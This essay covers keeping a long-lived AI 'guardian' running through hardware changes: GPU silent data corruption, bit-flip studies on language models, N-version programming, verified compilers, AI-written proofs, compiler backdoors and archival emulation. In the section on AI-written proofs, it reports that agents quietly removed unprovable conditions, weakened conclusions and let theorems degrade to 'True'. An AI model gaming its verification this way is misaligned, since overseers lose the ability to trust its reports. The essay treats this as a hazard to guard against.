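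The automaton also needs power, because correcting errors requires steps that discard information, and in a physical machine this uses energy and produces heat. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) shows that noise quickly erases the information stored in automata whose every step can run backwards. The design is also hard to use. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes an automaton so large, with such complicated rules, that researchers had considered it difficult even to run on a computer.

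A guardian's operators have an easier task than the one Gács set himself because they can replace bad machines, but they first have to identify them.

### What defective processors do

Meta, which runs one of the world's largest fleets of AI hardware, reports silent data corruption in about one device in a thousand. Bit flips caused by cosmic rays, an older problem, affect about one in a million. If each replica of the guardian needs 16 processors and the operators replace them every five years, it will use 32,000 processors in 10,000 years. At Meta's rate, about 32 of them would be defective, or nearly 100 across three replicas. Some would compute the guardian's decisions for months before anyone noticed the defect.

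The most detailed account of such devices is *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It examines 23 defective graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most neural-network computation, from ByteDance's training clusters. Testing before deployment revealed only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% more within six months, and the remaining 40% around a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a device starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time. The data cover only about the first year, not years two to five.

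Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. These tests mostly run intensive artificial calculations, but many of the faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. One GPU got 32-bit multiplications wrong for all the inputs the researchers tried, while another made errors only for inputs within certain ranges, and its results were off by less than a thousandth. Temperature readings, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy devices. Detailed monitoring could also hide the fault. On two of the GPUs, the error rate fell when the researchers recorded intermediate results, probably because the recording changed the timing.

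To confirm a fault, the researchers reran the exact work that had first made them suspect it. The share of reruns that went wrong ranged from 100% down to 10⁻⁶%, or one in 100 million. A tester would need about 300 million reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare at least once. If a guardian with such a fault made one decision a second, it would get one wrong about every three years.

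Faults this rare are very hard to find by testing, but voting easily corrects the errors they cause. If two of three replicas had independent faults of this kind, both would err on the same decision about once in 10¹⁶ decisions, or once in 300 million years. The operators would learn of a fault only when it caused an error, which the other two replicas would outvote. ByteDance's diagnostic system similarly gives two groups of machines identical work, compares hashes of their results, and treats any difference as evidence of a defect. It has identified 40 defective GPUs. The comparison works only if healthy machines produce identical bits, so the engineers had to make every addition happen in a fixed order, which slowed training by less than 0.01%.

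The errors are often hard to spot. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, held one gate's signal at 0 or 1 throughout each run, and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the two kinds of result that software can easily recognise as absurd, so a program that checks only for these would miss about 99% of the corruption. About half of the corrupted values had become zero, often because a fault in the control circuits had stopped a calculation from running. Most of the rest were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers.

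### What a wrong number does to an answer

A wrong number inside a neural network often has no effect on the answer. Two groups have measured how often such errors do change it, by deliberately flipping bits while language models were running. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 13 million of these injected errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) covers three models on 13 tasks, with errors varied by where and when they occurred. Both studies used fairly small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion weights.

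Most bit flips have little or no effect on a model's output. Sun and colleagues found that a fault lowered performance by 2.28% on average. A network's layers repeatedly rescale their values and combine thousands of them, so a small error in an early layer usually shrinks before it reaches the output. Errors in the last three or four layers do more damage because few layers remain to shrink them. Errors in the first token (roughly, the first word) that a model generates are also harmful, since everything after it depends on it.

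Flips do the most harm when they hit the highest bit of the exponent. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, which used yes-or-no questions, flipping this bit reduced a model's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips at any other position left it above 80%. Damage to a stored weight is generally worse than a single error in a calculation, because the model reuses the bad weight for every word. The largest drop Sun and colleagues measured, 13%, came from damaged weights in a test of school mathematics.

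In the same mathematics test, the wrong answers were usually fluent. Damaged weights produced garbled or repetitive text, which an operator would notice, in about 13% of outputs, while errors in calculation did so in only about 1%. In one example, a plus sign in the second step of a solution became a minus sign, and the model reasoned correctly from there to a wrong result. A guardian that made this kind of mistake would explain a bad decision coherently, and a person reading the explanation might find nothing suspicious.

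These experiments probably don't match real defects closely. They flip one or two bits at random positions, whereas Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip errors, high bits changed less often than low ones, and many values became zero. Real faults may therefore cause fewer obvious failures and more mistakes that are hard to notice. The experiments also assume one temporary error per answer, but a worn-out circuit can repeat its error whenever similar numbers come up, so an average drop of 2% is weak evidence about a fault that affects the same kind of decision every time.

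The number format makes a considerable difference. Sun and colleagues also tested versions of a model with weights stored as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, and these kept nearly 100% of their performance under the same faults. Changing one bit of such a small integer can't make it enormous. The makers of a guardian could choose such a format at the start, though the model would lose a little accuracy.

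They could also add checks that take less computation than repeating everything. One checks matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the weights are (5, 6). The outputs are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and 4×5 + 6×6 is also 56. If the two totals differ, there has been an error. With thousands of inputs, this check takes only one extra row of multiplications. Huang and colleagues estimated that applying it to the most sensitive layers, about 31% of the matrix work, would prevent 80 to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. They also had the model generate its first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the harmful faults in that stage and delayed the first token by 3.4%. It missed faults that had already damaged the stored context used by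 both attempts.

A guardian should catch more than the 80 or 90% of harmful faults that may satisfy a company answering billions of routine questions. It can probably run every computation in full on three or five separate machines, and use checks that need little computation as an early warning. The machines have to vote before the guardian acts or writes anything to its memory. If a wrong result gets into the shared memory, all the replicas will later read it and agree on it, so the vote won't catch the error.

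### When every replica makes the same mistake

Voting can't remove an error that every replica shares, such as a mistake in the design of a processor's division circuit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't resolve such a case, but they consider it unlikely because GPU defects are rare and independent. Their assumption is reasonable for worn-out circuits, but not for errors in a design or a program.

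One remedy is to use different designs. In N-version programming, the software form of this method, several teams independently write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

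They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

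But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. In 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed at once, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates. Twice, eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input. The students had not copied from each other, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees instead of zero, depending on their order.

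The result drew strong criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that better testing and strict rules for isolating the teams would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

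In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported how often that happened. They also noted that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since analysed 20 programs written by a method much closer to UCLA's and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument on this question. But they concluded only that independence failed for this particular problem, and the programs in their experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

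Voting still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of over 600 times. A guardian's makers could reasonably hope for a gain like the one reported, but they should not rely on a failure rate calculated by multiplying the programs' individual rates, which assumes independence.

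Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. Rosenthal found much the same problem with storage.

The critics also argued that a system hasn't really failed if most of its programs fail but give different wrong answers, because the voter can detect the disagreement and withhold any output. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always stops without answering would be perfectly reliable. Stopping may be safe for a railway signal, which can turn red, but a guardian that stops no longer protects anyone, so its makers need to decide beforehand what it should do when its replicas disagree.

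Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. This makes the method practical for a guardian, whose programs will need rewriting for each new kind of processor. But 27 programs from one language model will probably share more mistakes than 27 programs by different students. The operators could reduce this problem by using several unrelated models and some human programmers.

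The operators can vary the processors too, running each replica on hardware from a different manufacturer so that a flaw in one design affects only one vote. They can also keep the guardian's past inputs and the results that earlier machines computed, and rerun those inputs on every new design. If all the new replicas agree with each other but not with the recorded result, either the new machines or the old ones were wrong. ByteDance's experience suggests using real past work for this rather than artificial tests. But a million recorded inputs have only about a 1% chance of exposing a flaw that affects one input in 100 million.

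## Translating the agent's programs for new processors

Rerunning recorded inputs on a new processor tests only those inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Proofs are attractive for the compiler that translates the guardian's programs, because a mistake in the compiler would affect every replica. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program specifies.

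### What the proof shows

A program's behaviour is everything an outside observer could see during one run: what it reads, what it prints, and whether it ever stops. A verified compiler is one for which the following has been proved: if the source program has no undefined behaviour (explained below), every behaviour of the compiled machine code is one that the source program allows.

Some languages allow a program to behave in more than one way on the same input. If a C program adds the results of two functions, the C standard doesn't specify which function runs first. When one function prints A and the other prints B, the program may print AB or BA. One compiler may choose the first order and its successor the second, and both satisfy the theorem, so a new version of the program could be correct and still behave differently from the old one. The guardian's programs therefore need a language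 in which each program has exactly one behaviour for each input.

A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, because it would never produce any machine code. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a separate proof that rules this out by showing that Axon produces machine code for every well-formed source program.

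The usual method of proof is simulation, which means showing that the machine code keeps step with the source program. Here is a program of two lines, with machine code for a processor that has a register R:

| Source line | Machine code | What must be true afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | (start) | Memory cell 100 holds x |
| y = x + 1 | Load cell 100 into R; add 1 to R | R holds y |
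| print 2 × y | Shift the bits of R one place left; output R | Both programs have printed the same number |

The proof goes row by row. Cell 100 holds x, so loading it puts x into R, and adding 1 makes R equal to y. Shifting a binary number one place left doubles it, just as writing a zero at the end of a decimal whole number multiplies it by ten. The processor therefore prints 2y. For example, both programs print 12 when x = 5, but the proof does not depend on x being 5.

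A compiler's developers do this for every kind of statement in the language rather than for a single program. They also prove each stage of the compiler correct separately, then combine the proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, gives the basic condition: whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program takes one or more steps and reaches the translation of the new source state. This shows that the machine code can do what the source program does. The theorem also requires that the machine code do nothing else, which follows if the processor is deterministic, because the machine code then has only one behaviour for each input.

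### Undefined behaviour

The example didn't cover what happens when a number gets too big. If x is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, then x + 1 doesn't fit. The C standard classes this as undefined behaviour, which means it places no requirements on what the program does next.

Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. A programmer might guard against overflow by writing "if x + 1 is less than x, stop". In a program without undefined behaviour that condition is never true, so a compiler may delete the check, and some do. If the guardian's first compiler kept the check and its fortieth deletes it, the guardian's behaviour changes even though both compilers are correct. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, defines overflow (the number wraps round to the most negative value), but a program that writes past the end of an array still has no guaranteed behaviour.

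The operators can avoid undefined behaviour by choosing a language that has none or by proving that their programs never trigger it. Testing can miss it for years, since a program may work correctly until someone recompiles it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports undefined behaviour in liblzma, a widely used compression library, when the decoder received no input. The researchers found it while proving parts of the library safe.

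### CompCert and ordinary compilers

CompCert translates nearly all of the C language for several families of processors. Its developers wrote its correctness proof in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, put the first version at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Rinard, relying on a paper about the first version, gives two person-years and 38,000 lines. The core of the current version has about 149,000 lines.

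In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how much such a proof helps. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and suspected a bug in any compiler whose version gave a different result from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, many of them in GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

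CompCert's errors were all in parts that its proof did not cover. In one case, the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of certain memory offsets, so the compiler could produce offsets that were too large. After the developers fixed such errors, six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code. CompCert had no bugs in its middle stages, where most optimisation happens, although all the other compilers did.

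The researchers also never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong answer. This suggests that operators without a verified compiler could catch most translation errors by compiling the guardian with three unrelated compilers and comparing the outputs of the three versions, though only for the inputs they test.

A verified compiler usually produces slower programs than an unverified one. Wang and colleagues found that code from GCC took about 20% less time to run than code from CompCert, a verified compiler, on 29 small test programs. A guardian could easily tolerate this slowdown.

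### Checking each translation instead

A guardian has only a few programs and needs to translate them once per move, so its operators don't need a proof that the compiler is correct for every possible program. They could use any compiler and then prove that each program's translation matches the original, a method called translation validation.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had spent about 20 person-years proving that its C code was correct. They still had to trust GCC to translate it. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed most of that trust in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), with a check that works on one function at a time:

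1. A tool reads the compiled instructions and, using a formal model of the ARM processor, turns them into a graph of simple steps.
2. Another tool turns the C version of the function into a graph of the same kind.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove that the two graphs give the same results for every input. For a loop, they prove that if the two versions match at the start of one pass, they also match at the start of the next.

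The check succeeded for all the functions in the original proof, about 9,500 lines of C, at GCC's first optimisation level, and for most of them at the second. The check did not cover hand-written assembly code or direct control of the hardware. It required no changes to GCC.

A compiler can also help by producing a certificate, a list of facts about the old and new programs that should make their equivalence easy to check. Axon does this for its optimisations. An early version of one optimisation wrongly assumed that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. The checker accepted the certificates for most loops, where this was true, but rejected them when a loop assigned several different constants to the same variable. The finished compiler drops any optimisation that fails the check and continues without it.

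Only the checker needs a proof, so engineers can change the optimisations freely. Axon's checker has about 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard later built three optimisations both ways and found that proving them correct once and for all took substantially more work than checking each use. The disadvantage of checking is slower compilation. Axon's slowest benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with checked optimisations and about one second without any, but that delay is acceptable for a guardian that recompiles every five years.

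*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of the finished binary of xv6, a small teaching version of the Unix kernel with 8,725 machine instructions. The theorem does not depend on the compiler or any other step that produced those instructions. It implies that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. It does not guarantee that the system prints anything, which matters for a guardian whose failure to act could be fatal.

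Translation validation or a direct proof about the binary seems to suit a guardian better than a verified general-purpose compiler. With either, the operators can use any compiler available in year 6,000, verified or not, and the solvers only have to handle the guardian's own programs.

### What the operators still have to trust

Even a complete proof depends on things outside it:

- **The meaning of the source language.** Axon's definition takes about 200 lines. If one of them is wrong, the compiler will faithfully preserve the wrong meaning.
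- **The model of the new processor.** Somebody has to write down what each instruction does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model and found a bug in it.
- **The chip.** The proof applies to the model, and a chip with a design mistake or a worn circuit doesn't follow the model.
- **The proof checker.** A bug in it could let a false proof through.
- **The programs at either end.** CompCert's proof runs from a parsed C program to a symbolic form of assembly language, so the parser, assembler and linker lie outside it. A proof about the binary avoids this gap.

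One of Rinard's two examples of trouble with the processor model involves x18, a register that Apple reserves for its own system software. Axon's model described only the hardware, so the compiler was free to use x18, and it did. An ordinary test revealed the problem, which the proofs had not caught.

The other example is an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the machine rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0, and if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. In Axon's model the instruction rounds twice, but the real processor rounds once. The source language also rounds twice, so the proof succeeds even though the chip produces different digits. This difference in rounding would affect nearly everything the guardian's neural network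 computes.

Using several independently written proof checkers gives some protection against a fault in any one of them. Lean, a newer proof assistant than Rocq, has checkers written by different people in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Lean's developers run a public site that compares such checkers, because a disagreement exposes bugs that running one checker alone would not. The checkers may share some mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did, but shared mistakes are probably rarer because a proof checker is small and its rules are exact.

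### How AI has changed the cost

Until recently, the main objection to this approach would have been the human work of writing proofs. If each move took as much work as seL4's original proof, the guardian's 2,000 moves would take 40,000 person-years. AI now does most of that work.

In February 2026 Paraskevopoulou reported on a proof for CertiRocq, a compiler for the language used inside Rocq. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 7,783 lines in about 96 hours, proving one stage of the compiler correct for programs that terminate. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related stage. Paraskevopoulou supplied that earlier proof as a template, explained the reasoning in plain language where the model got stuck, and corrected two lines at the end. In her follow-up essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (April 2026), she reports using AI to extend the result to programs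 that run forever. A guardian needs this extension because its main program should never stop.

Axon went further, with Claude writing an entire compiler and its proofs in 34 days. The proofs cover the path from the parsed program to symbolic assembly code for ARM processors. Rinard supervised, chose each next step, gave hints for one difficult optimisation, and pushed Claude to continue when it tried to settle for less. He skimmed the unproved parts, which are the language definition, processor model, parser and printer, and judged them broadly plausible, but he did not examine the verified code. Axon's source language is much simpler than C, and Claude's training data almost certainly included earlier verified compilers.

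The largest project so far, by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, was published in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 existing test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work. People had written the test programs years earlier, and an automatic conversion turned them into formal statements, mostly that the program does not crash or misuse memory.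 A guardian that never crashes could still give wrong answers, so its makers would have to specify much more.

Moving a finished proof to another processor can be quick compared with a five-year hardware cycle. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and verified in four weeks under one researcher. The agents completed the safety theorem for RISC-V on 6 November and the one for x86-64, a very different instruction set, 12 days later. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days for xv6, including the time to build their methods from scratch, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

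Proof assistants will also go out of use over 10,000 years, so the operators will have to move the proofs as well as the programs. Wang and colleagues moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, using AI agents supervised by one expert. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. There is no proof that the new version is equivalent to the old, but the two produced identical intermediate code at each of nine stages for more than 18,000 test programs.

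That project also shows how AI-written proofs can go wrong. In the first audit of the translated theorems, reviewing agents found 1,091 statements that had become simply "True". Because "True" is trivial to prove, the proof checker would have accepted all 1,091 proofs, even though they would have established nothing. Repeated review fixed these and other errors, and used about 59% of the project's recorded AI usage. Paraskevopoulou caught the model quietly removing a condition it couldn't prove, and Rinard saw his agent weaken conclusions and add assumptions. A proof checker can't detect such changes, because it checks only that each proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from what people meant to prove.

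The operators therefore have to read the theorem statements carefully, but they can leave the proofs to the checker. Even a dishonest author can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker, so the guardian could write the proofs for its own next translation, but it should not decide what counts as a correct translation. In the SafeJIT project the agent wrote both the specifications and the proofs, but a guardian's makers would want people to write or at least approve the specifications.

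### A backdoor that is missing from the source code

Even if the operators have read every line of source code for the guardian and the compiler, the machine code could still contain something that appears in neither. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so engineers use the existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson imagined adding two rules to a compiler. The first inserts a secret password when the compiler translates the program that checks passwords at login. The second inserts both rules when it translates a compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both rules from the source code. Anyone who later uses the infected compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another infected compiler. If the archived original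 already contained the rules, a guardian wouldn't find them by comparing each copy with it, and they could pass through all 2,000 moves.

Thompson's trick is hard to carry out in full, but attackers have exploited the same gap between source and binary. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, the software package that contains liblzma. The script that activated it was in the released package but not in the public source repository, where most people would have looked.

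David A. Wheeler's defence, set out in a 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. To check a compiler A, the operators need its source code and a second, unrelated compiler T:

1. They compile A's source with T. The result should do exactly what A does, but its own machine code will look different because T translates differently.
2. They use this result to compile A's source again.
3. They compare the output, bit by bit, with the original A, which its makers built by compiling A with itself.

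If A is clean, compilers that behave identically produce both sides of the comparison from the same source, so the bits must match. If A contains Thompson's rules, the bits won't match unless T contains a trap that affects A in the same way. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. In 2019 developers from three free operating systems, Guix, Nix and Debian, applied it to a small C compiler called Mes and got identical results. All three started from versions of GCC, though, so a trap from a common ancestor could have survived in all of them.

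The comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same bits. Ordinary builds often differ because they record the date, a folder name or the order in which a disk lists its files. The reproducible-builds movement removes these differences so that many people can build a program separately and compare hashes. Debian has run such tests for about a decade, and by the mid-2020s more than 90% of its packages came out identical. This protects against an attacker who tampers with one build machine, but not against an infected compiler that everyone uses.

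The most thorough defence is to start without a compiler. The Guix project announced in 2023 that it could build its software, over 20,000 packages, from a seed program of 357 bytes. The seed only turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. The builder uses it to make a slightly better version that can handle labels, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C, then Mes, then an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. People can read the source code for every stage after the seed. The seed itself is 714 hexadecimal digits, so a person could check it against the processor's manual in an afternoon or so, and it is too small to contain a trap that recognises compilers. Guix's builds still ran on an existing Linux kernel, with a ready-made program to direct them. A related project, live-bootstrap, can also build the kernel from a small seed. Neither project can rule out a trap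 in the chip, which Thompson warned would be almost impossible to detect.

Verified software has the same weak point. CompCert's proof covers its source code, but an unverified compiler for another language produced the copy that people run. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, solved this by running their compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, where every step is a logical deduction. This produced the compiler's machine code and a proof about that machine code. But the proof assistant is itself a compiled program, so its users should build at least one independent proof checker from a seed.

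### What to put in the archive

To rebuild its tools on a processor that doesn't exist yet, a guardian's archive would have to contain:

- the source code of its programs, in a small language that gives each program exactly one behaviour for each input;
- the definition of that language, both in formal logic and in ordinary prose;
- the theorems that a correct translation must satisfy, each with an explanation of why it has that form;
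- the rules of the logic, and the source code of several independent proof checkers, each short enough to rewrite from scratch;
- the source code of a compiler and a translation checker, with their proofs and the processor models from earlier moves as examples;
- every stage from the seed to the compiler, with the hash of each result, and instructions for writing a new seed.

All of this takes little storage. Even 180 million lines of proof, at 50 bytes a line, would take up 9 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the space needed for the weights.

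The operators need a new seed because the old one's 357 bytes are machine code for one instruction set. While the old machines still run, the operators can build the new tools twice, once on the old hardware and once from the new seed on the new hardware, and compare the results bit for bit. This would reveal a trap on either side, unless both had the same one. If the old machines have all failed, the operators can still build the tools from the new seed.

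The model of a future processor can't be archived in advance, so whoever designs the chip has to write it. The operators then have to test the model against the real hardware, including how the hardware rounds numbers. The model has to be correct each time the instruction set changes, and no earlier proof can make up for an error in it.

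## What decades of software preservation show

Archivists have dealt with a smaller version of the guardian's problem for decades, mainly through migration and emulation. Migration converts data and programs for each new platform. Emulation leaves them as they are and makes the new machine imitate the old one. An emulator reads the old program one instruction at a time and changes a simulated copy of the old machine's memory as the old processor would have. A guardian's operators would have to recompile or rewrite its programs at every move if they used migration, whereas with emulation they would keep the original machine code forever and write only a new emulator.

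### Rothenberg's case for emulation, and the replies

The computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg made the best-known argument for emulation in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, his 1999 report for the Council on Library and Information Resources. He argued that a string of bits can represent anything, so the only dependable way to recover what a file does is to run its original software. He expected migration, which converts files to newer formats, to fail in the long run. Every new format needs its own conversion, and archivists can't put the work off because the software that opens the old version may stop running. Each conversion can also lose something that later ones can't restore. Rothenberg compared this to translating Homer into modern English through every language in between, whereas scholars go back to the earliest text they can find.

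Rothenberg wanted to imitate the hardware rather than the application. Manufacturers need an exact description of a processor to build it, but nobody has a complete description of what a word processor does. One emulator can also run every program that ran on the old machine. His archive would hold the original files and software, a description of the old machine that did not depend on any existing computer, and plain-text instructions for using them. He suggested adding test programs for checking a new emulator before relying on it.

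Bearman (1999), in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records*, objected that saving and rerunning old systems would preserve the wrong thing. An archive that ran a company's old personnel system fifty years later could print payslips like the old ones, but it would have no record of what the employees actually received. Bearman wanted archives to keep everything that went into and came out of such systems instead. He made an exception for records that are executable code, so his objection doesn't apply to a guardian, which is valuable for what it will do next. But its operators do need a log of past inputs and outputs to test a new machine.

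Bearman's other, more serious objection was that an emulator needs specifications that manufacturers keep secret, which he called an absolute barrier. Rosenthal, one of NVIDIA's first employees, gives an example in *Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies* (2015). NVIDIA's first graphics chip, the NV1 of 1995, drew surfaces from a few curved patches, while all later chips used huge numbers of tiny triangles. The NV1's inner workings were trade secrets. NVIDIA had its own emulator, but it was very slow, the company never released it, and it has probably not survived. Rosenthal concluded that outsiders could not realistically emulate a recent GPU, even on another GPU. The guardian's makers would avoid this problem by defining its calculations, including the number formats, without reference to any particular chip.

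Most archives chose migration because, as Rosenthal explains, emulation used to require more skill than most readers had. The Web also made formats last longer, because nobody can update everything already published, so new browsers have to read old pages. Preparing an old operating system for emulation took between 2 and 20 hours, and badly written research software could take weeks. That much work per item matters to a library with half a million items, but hardly to the operators of one guardian.

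Rothenberg also predicted that more computing power would do little to reduce the work of migration, because people would have to do most of it by hand. AI has since proved him wrong, as the six-week move of CompCert's core to a new proof assistant showed. But he also warned that automatic conversion could silently corrupt whole collections, and some theorem statements were corrupted this way during the CompCert move, turning into "True".

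### A computer that fits on one page

Real processors are complicated, so writing a new emulator for one every time the hardware changes would be a lot of work. In 2001, Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed avoiding this with a universal virtual computer, an imaginary machine simple enough for future engineers to imitate from a written description. Archivists write their decoding programs for this machine today, and their successors only have to build the machine to run them. The idea follows from Lorie and van Diessen's point in *UVC* that a sequence of bits is meaningless to anyone who cannot decode it. Programmers built a version for the National Library of the Netherlands that could decode two common image formats.

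The design has only 25 basic instructions, according to the Long-term Digital Preservation Centre of Excellence's *Digital Information Archiving System* (2009), but it has an unlimited number of registers, each of unlimited length. In *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, Nguyen and Kay (2015) considered the design far too complicated. They estimated that its description took several dozen pages and that the machine would probably take weeks to build. They wanted a description that fit on one page and a machine that could be built as "a fun afternoon hack".

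Their machine, Chifir, has a memory of numbered cells that each hold a 32-bit number. An instruction takes four cells, one for the operation and three for the addresses A, B and C. Operation 7 adds the numbers in cells B and C and puts the total in cell A. If cell 501 holds 12 and cell 502 holds 30, the instruction "7, 500, 501, 502" puts 42 in cell 500. *Designing an archival virtual machine* (Sitaker, 2016) lists all 15 operations. The other 14 cover jumping to another instruction, copying, other arithmetic, comparison, one logical operation from which programmers can build all other logical operations, refreshing a screen, and waiting for a key press.

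Nguyen and Kay imagined a long-lasting disc engraved with software and a one-page description of the machine needed to run it. A forum thread, *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing*, describes the steps. The finder reads a short English text on the front, then uses a microscope to see a long series of 1s and 0s. The first bits form a picture of the page that describes the machine. The finder builds the machine, loads the remaining bits into its memory and starts it. Those bits contain an emulator of the Xerox Alto, a 1970s computer, and the Smalltalk software that ran on it.

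Programmers have tested the idea. In *Bootstrapping instruction set* (2018), Sitaker reports building Chifir in an hour, 32 minutes for the processor and 28 for the screen. Nobody in the forum thread could find a working copy of the Smalltalk disc, but *Cuneiforth* later presented a different system for nearly the same machine, with its own one-page picture. *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0* (2026) describes how another programmer rebuilt the machine from that picture in June 2026 and got the system running.

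That programmer found two faults in the page. According to the page, the machine moves on to the next instruction after every operation except the two jumps, but one of these jumps only if a certain cell holds zero. If the cell holds anything else, a machine built exactly to the page would repeat the same instruction forever. This mistake is easy to spot and correct. The other fault is worse, because the page does not specify what happens when a result is too large for a cell. For example, 100,000 times 100,000 is 10 billion, but a cell can hold at most 4,294,967,295. One builder might keep the lowest 32 bits, which gives 1,410,065,408. Another might store the largest possible number or stop the machine. All of them would have followed the page, but their machines would run the same program differently.

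Sitaker lists eight flaws in Chifir, including the lack of test programs. Sitaker's first test had a bug of its own, and it also exposed a bug in the new machine, so it was hard to tell which was at fault. Judging by these experiences, a guardian's page (or more likely several pages) would need to contain:

- the number and size of the memory cells, the order of bits and bytes in the stored file, and the cell where the program starts;
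- the result of each operation for every possible input, including overflow, division by zero, addresses beyond the end of the memory, and operation numbers with no meaning;
- how information from outside arrives, and how a program can tell the time (Chifir has no clock and stops all other work while it waits for a key, which would be dangerous in a guardian);
- test programs with their correct results.

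Good tests are probably the most valuable item on the list. *An outline of the design process*, about a later machine of this kind, sets a sensible standard: an implementation that passes all the tests should be more likely right than wrong, even on a computer that works in base ten or three instead of two. In *Long-term storage of digital information*, the Norwegian institute NR also suggests describing the machine in several ways, so that a reader who finds one description ambiguous can consult another.

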